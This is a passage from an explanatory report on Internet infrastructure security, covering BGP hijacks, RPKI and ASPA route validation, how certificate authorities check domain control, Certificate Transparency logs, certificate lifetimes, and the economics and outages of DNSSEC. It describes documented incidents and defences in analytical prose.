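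How much the attacker gains depends largely on the maximum length. If the ROA permits only the block that the holder announces, the attacker has to announce the same block, with a path one step longer than if they had used their own AS as the origin. Some networks will still prefer the attacker's route, but many will not. If the ROA also permits smaller blocks that the holder does not announce, the attacker can announce one of those, and no other route will compete with it. According to measurements cited by the IETF, this was possible in June 2017 for 84% of the blocks in ROAs that used the maximum-length field. *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) therefore advises holders to leave the field out except in particular circumstances.

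In August 2022 thieves stole about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, by announcing a smaller block inside Amazon's address space with a forged origin. An attack of the same kind in August 2026 lasted much longer. The German hosting company Hetzner, AS24940, announced 162.55.0.0/16 and had signed a ROA for it with a maximum length of 24, which allowed AS24940 to originate any of the 256 /24s inside. One of these, 162.55.80.0/24, contained the servers from which Softaculous distributed updates to Virtualizor, its software for managing virtual machines.

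At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route for that /24 appeared with a path ending in 6204, 62390, 24940. Hetzner had not announced it. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) traces the route to AS62390, the hosting company NexonHost, and suggests that an attacker had either broken in there or was a customer exploiting its weak security. Routers that checked the route found it valid because the last number in the path was Hetzner's and the prefix length was within the limit.

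The hijack lasted about 33 hours in two waves, with an eleven-hour gap between them. While it was active, about 72% of 368 vantage points sent their traffic for the block to the attacker, according to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026). Hetzner stopped the first wave after twelve hours by announcing the /24 itself. It withdrew this route the same afternoon, and the attacker resumed the hijack within six hours.

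The attacker also used the diverted traffic to obtain a genuine certificate, so Virtualizor's customers saw no warning. Some of their servers downloaded a malicious update during the hijack. Virtualizor puts the number at "a handful" but has no full list, because the requests never reached its own machines. One hosting provider found changes on 5 of its 34 servers, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026). The update program did not check the package for a signature. If it had checked for one using a key it already held, it would have rejected the false update wherever it came from.

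Hetzner has since reduced the maximum length to 16, which would make the same announcement invalid. An ordinary filter could also have stopped it. Engineers on the RIPE routing-wg mailing list (2026) noted that neither AS62390 nor its provider AS6204 had listed Hetzner among the networks whose routes they carried, so AS6204 had apparently accepted its customer's announcements without checking them.

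"Valid" therefore means only that at least one signed entry in the router's current copy of the records permits the AS number at the end of the path to originate this address block at this length. It doesn't show that this AS sent the announcement, that the networks listed on the path are neighbours, or that packets will follow that path. It also doesn't show whether the rightful holder or an intruder signed the entry.

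An attacker can pose as the AS itself. In July 2025 someone used forged identity documents to buy a connection from a multinational provider in the name of a company that held an AS number, then made short announcements under that number. LACNIC concludes that the attacker exploited the provider's failure to check who its customer was, rather than bypassing RPKI. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) traces the first report to a user who had trouble sending email.

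### Signing every step: BGPsec

BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, protects the path by having each AS sign the announcement before passing it on. Each signature covers the number of the AS that will receive the announcement next. If Hetzner signs an announcement to Deutsche Telekom, NexonHost cannot reuse that signature to pretend that it received the route from Hetzner. A router at the far end checks every signature to confirm that the announcement travelled along the listed path.

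Valid signatures do not show whether each network should have passed the route on. Suppose a small company buys connections from two providers and mistakenly announces to one all the routes it has received from the other. The providers may start to send each other's traffic through the company's network, which is too small to carry it. This is called a route leak. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) points out that every signature would be genuine, because the route did take that path.

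BGPsec also requires more computation than ROV, because routers have to sign announcements and check a signature for every step of every path, whereas for ROV they only consult a list. The chain of signatures ends at the first network that does not take part. According to Ipregistry, almost nobody has deployed BGPsec in the nine years since its publication.

### Checking whether a path is plausible: ASPA

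Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) is easier to deploy. Each AS signs a record listing its providers, the networks it pays to connect it to the rest of the Internet. Other networks download the record through RPKI together with the ROAs, and the format of BGP announcements stays the same. ASPA is not designed to prove which networks an announcement has passed through.

The check relies on the commercial relationships between networks. A network normally announces its own routes and its customers' routes to its providers, but passes its providers' routes only to its customers. An ordinary path therefore climbs from customer to provider, may take one step sideways between two networks that exchange traffic as equals, and then descends from provider to customer. A path that descends and then climbs again is either a leak or a forgery.

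Suppose that in August 2026 Hetzner had published a list of its providers, and NexonHost was not on it. A large network that received the forged route from its customer AS6204 could then have identified the path as invalid. A route received from a customer should have passed from customer to provider at every step, so NexonHost would have had to be on Hetzner's list.

A network that receives the same route from its own provider can't be as sure that the path is invalid, because providers may have passed the route down to their customers along the way. Hetzner's list alone doesn't rule out that NexonHost is Hetzner's customer and AS6204 is NexonHost's customer. The result is "unknown", and Azimov and colleagues recommend that networks treat unknown paths like valid ones. If AS6204 had also published its list, NexonHost would be missing from it too, and the path would be invalid. The check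 therefore works best close to the attacker, at the first large networks to receive the route from a customer or peer.

An attacker could respond by adding one of Hetzner's real providers, such as Deutsche Telekom, to the forged path between Hetzner and NexonHost. The step from Hetzner to Deutsche Telekom would pass, and the step from Deutsche Telekom to NexonHost would fail only if Deutsche Telekom had also published a record. Each additional record forces the attacker to forge a longer path. If every network from Hetzner up to the top of the hierarchy has published one, no forged path of this kind can get past a network that checks routes from its customers and peers. A longer path is a handicap only when the attacker announces the same block as the holder, so the holder still needs to set a tight maximum length even with ASPA.

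ASPA may also fail when the attacker is one of the victim's own providers, because the false path then contains a relationship that the victim has confirmed. Azimov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the two normally have a contract and the customer can sue or leave. Their argument is reasonable for a provider that attacks deliberately, but weaker for one whose routers an attacker has taken over. In the July 2025 case, a list of providers from the rightful holder of the AS number could have exposed the impostor, unless that list already included the multinational provider.

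The main difficulty with ASPA is keeping the records accurate. If a network leaves out a provider, others may reject its genuine routes. A company that uses a second provider only in emergencies, such as to absorb a flood of attack traffic, should list that provider beforehand, because a new record takes time to spread. As of August 2026, the IETF's working group had agreed on the method but had not yet published it as a standard, and by early September under 3% of ASes had a record. Holders can publish these records through the same registry accounts as their ROAs, so an intruder who obtained an account password, as happened at Orange España, could replace the list of providers too.

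## Certificates and public logs: catching false bindings

The certificate check can protect the importer's agent even after a forged DNS answer or a false route. It doesn't depend on resolvers or the networks along the route, so it protected web users for years while most zones were unsigned and few networks checked routes. In the Route 53 theft, the check failed because people clicked past a warning. An operator can set an agent's software to refuse the connection instead.

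The weak point is how a certificate authority decides who may have a certificate.

### The domain-control check

To get a certificate for translate.example, an applicant sends a certificate authority a request with a public key. The authority replies with a random value and asks the applicant to put it on the domain's website or in its DNS records. The authority then looks for the value and signs the certificate if it finds it. Because the site may be getting its first certificate, the authority often fetches the page over plain HTTP, with no encryption or signature.

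The protection is therefore partly circular. Certificates are meant to protect users when DNS or BGP fails, but the authority relies on both for its check. An attacker who briefly diverts the authority's traffic for translate.example can apply for a certificate with their own key, receive the authority's request and return the right value. The attacker then has a genuine certificate to show to the importer's agent.

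Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues at Princeton tried this on the live Internet in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018). They attacked a domain they had registered for the purpose, on addresses allocated to them for research, so no real users were at risk. The victim's server announced a /23 block through a network in Los Angeles. The attacking server, in London, announced a /24 inside it through an exchange in Amsterdam. A few minutes later the researchers applied to the five largest certificate authorities, and all five issued a certificate without any employee looking at the request. Let's Encrypt took 35 seconds, Comodo 51 seconds, GlobalSign four minutes, Symantec six minutes and GoDaddy under ten minutes.

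A hijack like this cuts off the victim's site, and the owner will probably notice. The researchers therefore tried a less noticeable version, adding the networks between attacker and victim to the announced path. A router ignores a route that already contains its own AS number, so those networks kept the genuine route. The attacker could then pass traffic through them to the victim, and the site stayed reachable. The researchers needed as little as 35 seconds to go from the announcement to reading a simulated user's encrypted traffic.

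In a sample of 1.8 million certificates, 72% of the domains were in address blocks larger than a /24, so an attacker almost anywhere could capture their traffic by announcing a smaller block. In modelled attacks that announced the same block as the victim, the attacker had, for half the domains, at least a 43% chance of deceiving an authority chosen at random from the ten largest, and at least a 70% chance with the most exposed of the ten. Browsers accept a certificate for any domain from any authority on their lists, so a careful authority gives its customers little protection if the attacker can apply to another.

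Thieves used the method on 3 February 2022 against users of KLAYswap, a Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's web page loaded code from developers.kakao.com, a site belonging to the technology company Kakao. The thieves announced Kakao's addresses from AS9457, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* (2022), and obtained a certificate for the site from the authority ZeroSSL. They then served altered code that sent users' transfers to themselves, even though both companies had set up encryption correctly. KLAYswap said the attack lasted two hours, according to the Internet Society's *KlaySwap*. The thieves took about $2 million and kept about half of it after fees and exchange losses, according to *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web’s security to steal $2 million* by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues.

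Phill Hallam-Baker, who worked on web certificates at VeriSign in the 1990s, disputed the word "fundamental" in a comment on that article. He blamed the exchange for letting code in a browser control large payments, and recalled that the designers of web certificates only wanted to make online shopping as safe as shopping in person. Birge-Lee agreed that a better design would have stopped this attack, but replied that the thieves could have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain instead. An agent that pays whoever presents a valid certificate is vulnerable to the same kind of hijack.

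### Checking from several places

A false route for the victim's own address block misdirects traffic from only some networks, so an authority can repeat the check from several distant places and refuse the certificate if the results differ. Let's Encrypt began doing this for every certificate in February 2020. Two years later it was still the only authority that did, so the KLAYswap thieves could get a certificate from another one.

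The other authorities had known of the problem since August 2018, when Hollebeek's *BGP attacks on Validation* (2018) pointed them to the Princeton paper a week after its presentation. A common rule came six years later, when the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on requirements for public certificates, passed *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) without a vote against. The ballot cited the thefts from KLAYswap and Celer Bridge.

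CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* phase the rule in. From 15 March 2025, authorities had to check from at least two remote locations as well as their primary one, but could issue the certificate even if the remote checks failed. Since 15 September 2025, they have had to refuse if too many remote checks fail. With two to five remote locations, one may disagree with the primary. The minimum rose to three remote locations in March 2026 and four in June, and rises to five on 15 December 2026. The locations must be at least 500 km apart and may not share a DNS cache, since one forged answer could otherwise mislead them all.

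Suppose a hijack captures a share *p* of the Internet, and each location falls within that share independently of the others. With four remote locations, the attacker has to deceive the primary and at least three of the four:

*p* × [*p*^4 + 4*p*^3(1 − *p*)]

This is about 0.5% for *p* = 0.2, compared with 20% for a single check, and about 49% for *p* = 0.72. In practice the locations are not independent, because distant networks may share a provider, so the chance for a small hijack could be higher. The rules also allow unlimited retries. A retry helps the attacker little if the authority uses the same locations and the routes have not changed, but it helps more if the authority picks new locations.

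The second value of *p* roughly matches the reach of the Virtualizor hijack in August 2026. The attacker obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, even though it had been checking from several places for six years. Birge-Lee and colleagues had warned in 2018 that such checks do not stop hijacks that spread worldwide, and hijacks of smaller blocks can spread that far. A ROA with a tight maximum length leaves the attacker competing for the same block, where the extra locations help most. However, the Forum recommends but does not require that those locations use networks that drop invalid routes.

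### DNSSEC and limits on who may issue

An attacker can also hijack the route to a domain's DNS servers and give the authority a false address. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, include these servers when measuring how well the checks resist hijacks. If the domain's holder has signed its DNS records, the authority can detect the false address by checking the signatures, but until recently it was not required to do so.

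CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) made the signature check compulsory from 15 March 2026 for domains that use DNSSEC. If the check fails, the authority may not treat the error as permission to issue. Email-based domain checks, which the Forum is phasing out, are exempt. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarifies that remote locations may skip the signature check. This leaves a limited gap, since no certificate can be issued unless the primary location's check succeeds. The rule's main limitation is that few domains with certificates use DNSSEC, so it makes no difference to most lookups.

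Even for a signed domain, a false route can take the authority's request for the web page to the attacker. The holder can prevent this with a CAA record in DNS, which names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Two further settings in the record restrict issuance to one customer account and to certain kinds of check. Authorities must obey these settings from 15 March 2027, following a May 2026 vote described in Feisty Duck's *Issue 137 ACME CAA extensions to become mandatory*.

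Suppose translate.example signs its zone and allows certificates to be issued only to its own account at one authority, and only after a check through DNS. The check then no longer depends on correct routing, because an attacker who controls routes cannot forge the DNS value, switch to the web-page check or apply to another authority that follows the rules. A thief who takes over the holder's registrar or DNS account can still pass the check from every location.

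### DigiNotar and the missing record

These measures are meant to prevent false certificates, but they assume the authority carries out its checks. In 2011 an intruder took over the machines of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and could sign certificates without any check. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report on the investigation by the security company Fox-IT, gives the chronology. The intruder entered the network on 17 June, reached the servers that managed certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem.

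DigiNotar had missed a certificate for all of Google's subdomains. From 4 August, someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, probably after sending them to false servers by DNS cache poisoning. The certificate became public on 28 August, and DigiNotar revoked it the next evening. By then, it had reached 298,140 Internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

Fox-IT found 531 false certificates but could not establish whether there were more, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. As nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were genuine, software makers had to remove it from their lists of trusted authorities. Google had no list of issued certificates to consult either, and a company usually did not see the false certificates that were shown to people in its name.

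### A public log, worked by hand

*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes Certificate Transparency, which keeps a record of certificates outside the authority that issues them. The authority submits each certificate to a public log, usually just before issuing it, and receives a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's commitment to add the certificate. Chrome and Safari refuse certificates without timestamps, so an intruder who wants a certificate these browsers accept has to let a log publish it. The importer's agent gets this benefit only if its own software checks for timestamps.

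The log's operator must not be able to remove an embarrassing entry. The log therefore arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. The log then signs the root together with the number of entries.

A toy version combines *x* and *y* by calculating 3*x* + 7*y* and keeping the last two digits. Suppose seven certificates have the hashes 12, 45, 83, 27, 64, 21 and 90.

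| Certificates covered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438 | 38 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 × 64 + 7 × 21 = 339 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 38 = 419 | 19 |
| 5 to 7 | 3 × 39 + 7 × 90 = 747 | 47 |
| 1 to 7 (root) | 3 × 19 + 7 × 47 = 386 | 86 |

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For certificate 4, whose hash is 27, the log supplies 83, 51 and 47. The person checking combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, and 19 with 47 to get 86, which matches the signed root. If the log had a different certificate in fourth place, with the hash 28 for example, the same steps would give 33 instead of 86. A proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes.

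A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the root, 19, when the log had four certificates. The log supplies 47, and combining 19 with 47 gives the new root, 86, so the first four entries must be unchanged. If they instead saved the root when the log had six certificates, it was 30, the combination of 19 and 39. The log then supplies 19, 39 and 90. The first two reproduce the old root, and all three together give the new one.

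The toy rule is easy to cheat because anyone can work backwards to numbers that fit. Real logs use hash functions that make this infeasible.

### Someone has to look

A public log checks that a certificate comes from a recognised authority, but not that the right person applied for it. If a hijacker obtains a certificate for translate.example, the entry looks like any other, and only the domain's holder can be sure that the request was unauthorised. The holder can detect the entry with a monitor, a program that regularly downloads new entries and looks for the domain's name. But the holder has to run the monitor or pay a company to do it, so a small translation firm that has never heard of these logs gets no warning.

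Even a domain holder who watches the logs may learn of a false certificate too late. For example, a log can take a day to add a certificate after signing its timestamp, and the KLAYswap theft was over in two hours. But the DigiNotar interception lasted more than three weeks, so a log monitor at Google could have cut it short.

A dishonest log could also keep two trees, showing victims the one that contains the false certificate and showing monitors the other. Proofs within each tree would be correct, so nobody would notice without comparing the signed roots. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a party that users must trust. *GECKO* (2025), a proposal for certificates tied to physical places, cites the usual remedies: monitors, and "gossip", in which users and monitors exchange the roots they have seen.

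### Why lifetimes became shorter

Once someone has found a false certificate, browsers need to stop accepting it. Authorities publish revocation lists with the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, but these lists can be large, and a saved copy soon goes out of date. Browsers could instead check each certificate with the authority through a protocol called OCSP. Most accepted a certificate if they got no reply, according to *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, an article by AppViewX, which sells certificate management. If a browser does this, an attacker who already controls the connection can block the query and keep using the false certificate.

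OCSP queries also reveal which sites people visit. Fox-IT could count the victims in Iran because their browsers had queried DigiNotar about the false Google certificate. In March 2024 the CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional for certificate authorities and required them to publish revocation lists. A list can still include only certificates that someone knows about, which was the problem at DigiNotar.

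A browser checks expiry by comparing the date in the certificate with its own clock. It needs no revocation list or query, so an attacker cannot prevent the check by blocking traffic. The Forum capped lifetimes at 825 days in 2018. The maximum has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Apple proposed this schedule, and Google's Chrome team, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo endorsed it, according to Sectigo's *Root Causes 486* (2025).

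The same schedule limits how long an authority may rely on an earlier domain-control check. The limit was 398 days until March 2026, is now 200, and will be 10 from March 2029. An attacker who passes the check during a short hijack will therefore have less time to obtain more certificates before having to pass it again.

Dimitris Zacharopoulos, a participant in the Forum, asked in February 2025 whether members who believed revocation did not work should develop something better instead of only shortening certificate lifetimes. The cases so far justify his question. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was in use for 25 days, which could fit within a 47-day lifetime, and the KLAYswap thieves needed theirs for two hours.

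## Why some defences spread and others stalled

Web certificates and DNSSEC are about the same age. Netscape released SSL 2.0, an early version of the protocol behind HTTPS, in 1995, and the IETF published the first DNSSEC standard in January 1997. Almost all web traffic now uses HTTPS, while about 93% of domains still lack a complete DNSSEC chain. Both rely on the same kind of digital signature, so the cryptography doesn't explain the difference in adoption. The burdens and benefits of deploying each one explain much more of it.

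### Signing, checking and both

A signature protects someone only if one party publishes it and another checks it. "Adoption" can therefore mean the share of names or routes with signed records, the share of users or networks that check them, or the share of traffic for which both happen, and these shares can differ widely.

*Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (APNIC, 2026), by Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, reports that the DNSSEC validation rate was 36% in 2025 and that 7% of domains had a secure delegation, meaning a DS record in the parent zone. Validation hardly changed in early 2026. The transcript of ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (1 of 3)* (2026) gives APNIC Labs' estimate for the end of February as 35.14%, and says the number of DS records had just passed 25 million. Jantzen and Thomassen put .com at 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world total,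 which implies a total of about 380 million. On that basis, about 6.6% of domains had a DS record.

The validation rate depends on resolver operators. A large Internet provider can start checking signatures for millions of customers with one configuration change, which most of them will never notice. The delegation rate depends on domain holders and their registrars.

In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), chief scientist Geoff Huston estimated that about 1% of DNS queries were for signed names and came from users whose resolvers checked signatures. He multiplied the share of users with checking resolvers, about a third, by the share of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver that were for signed names, 3.2%. This assumes that users with checking resolvers look up signed names as often as everyone else, which is doubtful because signing and checking tend to be common in the same countries.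 In the Netherlands, for example, 62% of .nl names were signed in autumn 2024 and about 61% of queries for .nl names came from checking resolvers, according to SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*.

The same calculation gives a higher result today. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's published data, reports that signed names made up about 8% of queries until July 2026 and 10.36% in September. TechnologyChecker suspects that much of the increase came from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers. With 35% of users behind resolvers that check signatures, roughly 3–4% of queries would now involve both a signed name and a resolver that checks the signature.

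TechnologyChecker's headline figure is much lower, with only 0.57% of queries "protected", but it appears to measure end-to-end security. Cloudflare Radar defines this as the share of queries for signed names in which the client also used encryption or was DNSSEC-aware. Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures for all its users, so many queries outside the 0.57% also received a checked answer. They lacked protection only between the resolver and the user's device.

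For routes, *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World* (Osterweil, 2026) found that 61.3% of announced IPv4 blocks were valid under RPKI in early 2026, 38% had no ROA and 0.9% were invalid. By July about two-thirds had a ROA. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* measures how far invalid routes spread, which is rarely to more than a third of the Internet. This is a better measure than a count of the networks that drop invalid routes, which would be misleading because one large carrier matters more than hundreds of small networks.

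ASPA deployment has barely started. In a review for APNIC (2026), Job Snijders counted 556 ASes that had published a list of their providers at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. More than 78,000 ASes take part in Internet routing.

| Defence | Signed | Checked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 7% of domains (2025) | 35% of users (February 2026) | Roughly 3–4% of queries (2026 estimate) |
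| ROAs and ROV | About two-thirds of announced blocks (July 2026) | Invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet (2026) | No figure |
| ASPA | Under 3% of ASes (September 2026) | No figure | No figure |
| HTTPS | 96% of the top 1,000 sites (2025) | Browsers check by default | Over 97% of web requests to Cloudflare (2024) |

The 96% HTTPS figure for the top sites comes from Slashdot's *DNS Security is Important But DNSSEC May Be a Failed Experiment*, which compares it with 34% "deployment" for DNSSEC. The 96% counts websites, but the 34% is close to the share of users whose resolvers check signatures. DNSSEC would look considerably worse if the comparison used the share of websites that sign their DNS records.

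### When signing pays

Suppose the holder of translate.example is deciding whether to sign its zone. Let *v* be the share of clients that check signatures, *L* the yearly loss the holder would expect to avoid if all clients checked, and *c* the yearly cost of signing, including outages the holder causes by mistake. Signing pays when

*v* × *L* > *c*

The argument rests on four premises:

1. A signature prevents a loss only when the client checks it, so the holder avoids *v* × *L* and not the whole of *L*.
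2. The holder has to pay for keys, software and staff time even if hardly anyone checks.
3. *L* includes only losses that fall on the holder and that no other defence would prevent. Money stolen from a customer doesn't count unless the customer claims it back or leaves.
4. Holders sign when it pays them to do so.

If these are true, a low *v* discourages signing. Checking signatures also protects few users when few names are signed, so resolver operators and the people who sign names can each reasonably wait for the other.

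Outages make matters worse in a way the formula hides. A mistake in signing makes a name unreachable only for clients that check. Let *f* be the fixed cost, and *O* the yearly loss the holder would expect from such mistakes if all clients checked. Then *c* = *f* + *v* × *O*, and signing pays when

*v* × (*L* − *O*) > *f*

More checking therefore helps only if *L* is larger than *O*. If the holder expects its own mistakes to do as much damage as attackers would, signing is never worthwhile, even when every client checks.

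The numbers in this table are invented. Signing by hand costs the holder $300 a year and carries a 2% yearly chance of an outage that would cost $10,000 if all clients checked, so *O* is $200. Automation reduces the fixed cost to $20 and the chance of an outage to 0.2%.

| Situation | *v* | *L* | Benefit, *v* × *L* | Cost, *f* + *v* × *O* | Does signing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 35% | $2,000 | $700 | $300 + $70 = $370 | Yes |
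| HTTPS already prevents 90% of the loss | 35% | $200 | $70 | $300 + $70 = $370 | No |
| The same, but all clients check | 100% | $200 | $200 | $300 + $200 = $500 | No |
| HTTPS, with automated signing | 35% | $200 | $70 | $20 + $7 = $27 | Yes |

Huston's explanation for DNSSEC's slow growth fits the second row. An application usually can't tell whether its resolver checked a signature, so it has to verify the server itself, and HTTPS already does that. He also points out that much of the burden falls on parties who gain little, such as the operators of parent zones and resolvers.

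*Rates of HTTPS misconfiguration vs DNSSEC misconfiguration* (Thomassen, 2026) estimates that 1–2% of DNSSEC-signed domains are misconfigured, for example with an expired signature or a DS record for a key that no longer exists. HTTPS sites have comparable faults, such as expired certificates, but a browser explains a certificate error and often lets the user continue. When a resolver rejects a DNSSEC signature, the site usually seems not to exist.

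### Certificates, Dutch names and Chinese routes

HTTPS eventually had every term of the formula in its favour. Browsers check certificates by default, so *v* was close to 100% from the start, and a site that installed a certificate could encrypt its traffic at once without waiting for other sites. The remaining obstacle was *c*, because certificates cost money and somebody had to renew them by hand. In late 2015 Let's Encrypt began issuing them free, with software that requested and renewed them automatically.

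Browser makers then penalised sites that did not encrypt. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", so a shop without a certificate risked losing customers even if nobody ever attacked it. This adds a penalty *p* for not signing, and the condition becomes *v* × *L* + *p* > *c*. Huston credits free certificates and the close cooperation between browser makers and the companies that run web servers. The two changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. DNSSEC has no equivalent label, so a visitor to an unsigned domain sees nothing unusual.

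The Dutch registry, SIDN, charged registrars less for correctly signed .nl names. A registrar can sign thousands of names with one change to its software, so a small discount on each can cover the cost even if the individual holders gain almost nothing. The result fits the model, with 62% of .nl names signed in 2024 against about 5% of .com names. But the discount probably doesn't explain all of this. Dutch resolvers also check signatures more often than the world average, which raises *v*, and Lewis (2024) writes in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* that registries' financial incentives have not been enough to make the economics favourable in general.

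China's ROA coverage rose even faster, from 4% of routes in April 2026 to 81% in July. Kentik reports that CNNIC, the country's Internet address registry, published records for the main providers, and that the entries derived from them grew from 2,336 to 95,535. A single ROA, apparently for China Mobile's main network, grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

The formula explains why these records were worth publishing. Large networks abroad already dropped invalid routes, so a Chinese provider gained protection as soon as its ROA spread. It doesn't explain the timing, because those networks had been dropping invalid routes for years while China's coverage stayed near zero. Kentik gives no reason for the change, but its speed suggests that a few organisations decided for the whole country. Wealth and technical skill evidently don't determine coverage either. South Korea has ROAs for almost none of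 its routes, while North Korea has them for all four of its address blocks, although a mistake in its first attempt took the whole country offline.

Checking routes is a harder problem than publishing ROAs, because much of the benefit goes to others. At the ICANN workshop, Andrei Robachevsky of the Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit, called this a collective action problem. A network that filters carefully is still exposed if others don't, and once everyone else filters, it would be safe even if it did nothing. He doubts that regulation can help, since no government has authority over all the networks involved. His organisation instead runs MANRS, a programme that asks networks to commit to minimum standards and publishes measurements of whether they comply.

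China's case qualifies his view of regulation. A national body can evidently get a country's records published within months, though it can't make foreign networks check them. Some evidence also favours voluntary standards. Kentik reports no major leaks involving a Chinese telecoms company since China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020. But other networks were introducing route filters in the same years, so MANRS may not be the only reason.

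### When a registry breaks its own signatures

IANIX's *Major DNSSEC Outages and Validation Failures* (2025), a list kept by a critic of DNSSEC, has well over a hundred entries for top-level domains since 2009. It omits some failures, including that of .ru on 30 January 2024.

The .ru registry replaces its zone-signing key four times a year. According to the technical report *Postmortem сбоя в ДВУ .RU 30.01.24* (2024), a software fault on 30 January 2024 left two key pairs with the same key tag, a short number that helps software find the right key. The registry's system signed records with the old key but published the new one, so the signatures did not match. The failure began at 18:28 Moscow time, and resolvers that checked signatures rejected the answers. Internet Society's *DNSSEC Failure Causes Massive Website Outages on Russian Internet* (2024) lists Tinkoff Bank, the search engine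 Yandex and the phone company MTS among the services affected. At 19:29 the operators of Russia's national resolvers began switching off signature checks for .ru. The registry restored the previous keys at 21:00, and the national resolvers resumed checking at 01:07 the next day.

Germany's registry, DENIC, had a similar failure on 5 May 2026. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) traces it to software that created a different key pair for each of three hardware signing modules, when it should have created one pair and copied it to all of them. The three pairs had the same key tag, and DENIC published only one of the public keys, so about two-thirds of the signatures were invalid. Tests had missed the fault because the test system had only one module. Three monitoring programs detected the bad signatures, but DENIC did not handle their alerts correctly, and access to .de names was disrupted for about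 three hours.

Domains without DNSSEC failed too, because many of the signed proofs that they had no DS record were now invalid. A German company could not have avoided the outage by leaving its own domain unsigned, so such failures don't belong in *c* when a holder decides whether to sign. They do affect a resolver operator's decision whether to check signatures, because operators who checked them had to deal with complaints, while resolvers that ignored them worked normally all evening.

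When a resolver is failing closed, its operator can wait for the registry to fix the fault or make the resolver fail open. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes how Cloudflare did some of each after bad signatures appeared for .de at about 19:30 UTC. At first, Cloudflare's resolver continued to serve answers cached before the failure, even after they had expired, which kept many popular sites reachable. At 22:17 UTC, its engineers told the resolver to treat .de as unsigned. All .de names worked again, but the resolver would now have accepted a forged answer for any of them.

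The engineers accepted this risk because the fault was public and confirmed, and it affected every resolver that checked signatures. They judged that no user would prefer an error to an unchecked answer. That seems right for someone reading the news, but less so for software about to make a payment. It also matters that people made the decision, because if resolvers automatically stopped checking after a certain number of failures, an attacker could turn off the checks by sending enough bad signatures.

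Two months later the operator of Albania's .al domain replaced its key while the root zone still had a DS record for the old one. Cloudflare tried to contact the operator and got no reply, partly because the contact addresses ended in .al. Cloudflare suspended checks for .al about three hours after the failure began. The operator then withdrew the DS record from the root zone, which restored service for everyone but left .al unsigned. It was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account (2026).

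During the Albanian outage, Cloudflare's resolver for the first time attached a code to each affected answer to show that it had suspended DNSSEC checks. Previously, such an answer looked the same as a checked one. An agent's software could read the code and postpone a transaction, provided a secure connection to the resolver prevents anyone from removing the code.

ROV puts operators in this position less often. A router that drops an invalid route for a small block may still have a valid route for a larger block that contains it, but a resolver that rejects the only answer it can get has nothing else to return, except perhaps an old copy.

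### Checks that hide an attack

While only some networks check routes, a network that drops a false route and falls back to the one for the larger block may still send its traffic to the wrong place, and may no longer be able to see that this is happening.

Yihao Chen and colleagues call this problem stealthy hijacking and describe a case in *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (APNIC, 2025). AS3758 held 203.127.0.0/16 and announced it correctly. AS17894 announced 203.127.225.0/24, a small part of that block, probably by accident. AS37100 checked route origins, found the /24 invalid and dropped it, so its routing table contained only the genuine /16.

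AS37100 sent packets for the /16 to AS6762, which did not check origins. AS6762 had both routes and followed the one for the smaller block, so packets for 203.127.225.1 went to AS17894. The researchers confirmed this on 10 February 2025 with a traceroute, which lists the routers along a packet's path. An engineer who looked only at AS37100's routing table would have seen nothing wrong.

AS37100's traffic would have gone to AS17894 even without the check, so checking did not cause the diversion. But if AS37100 had accepted the /24, the false route would have appeared in its routing table, where monitoring software could have found it.

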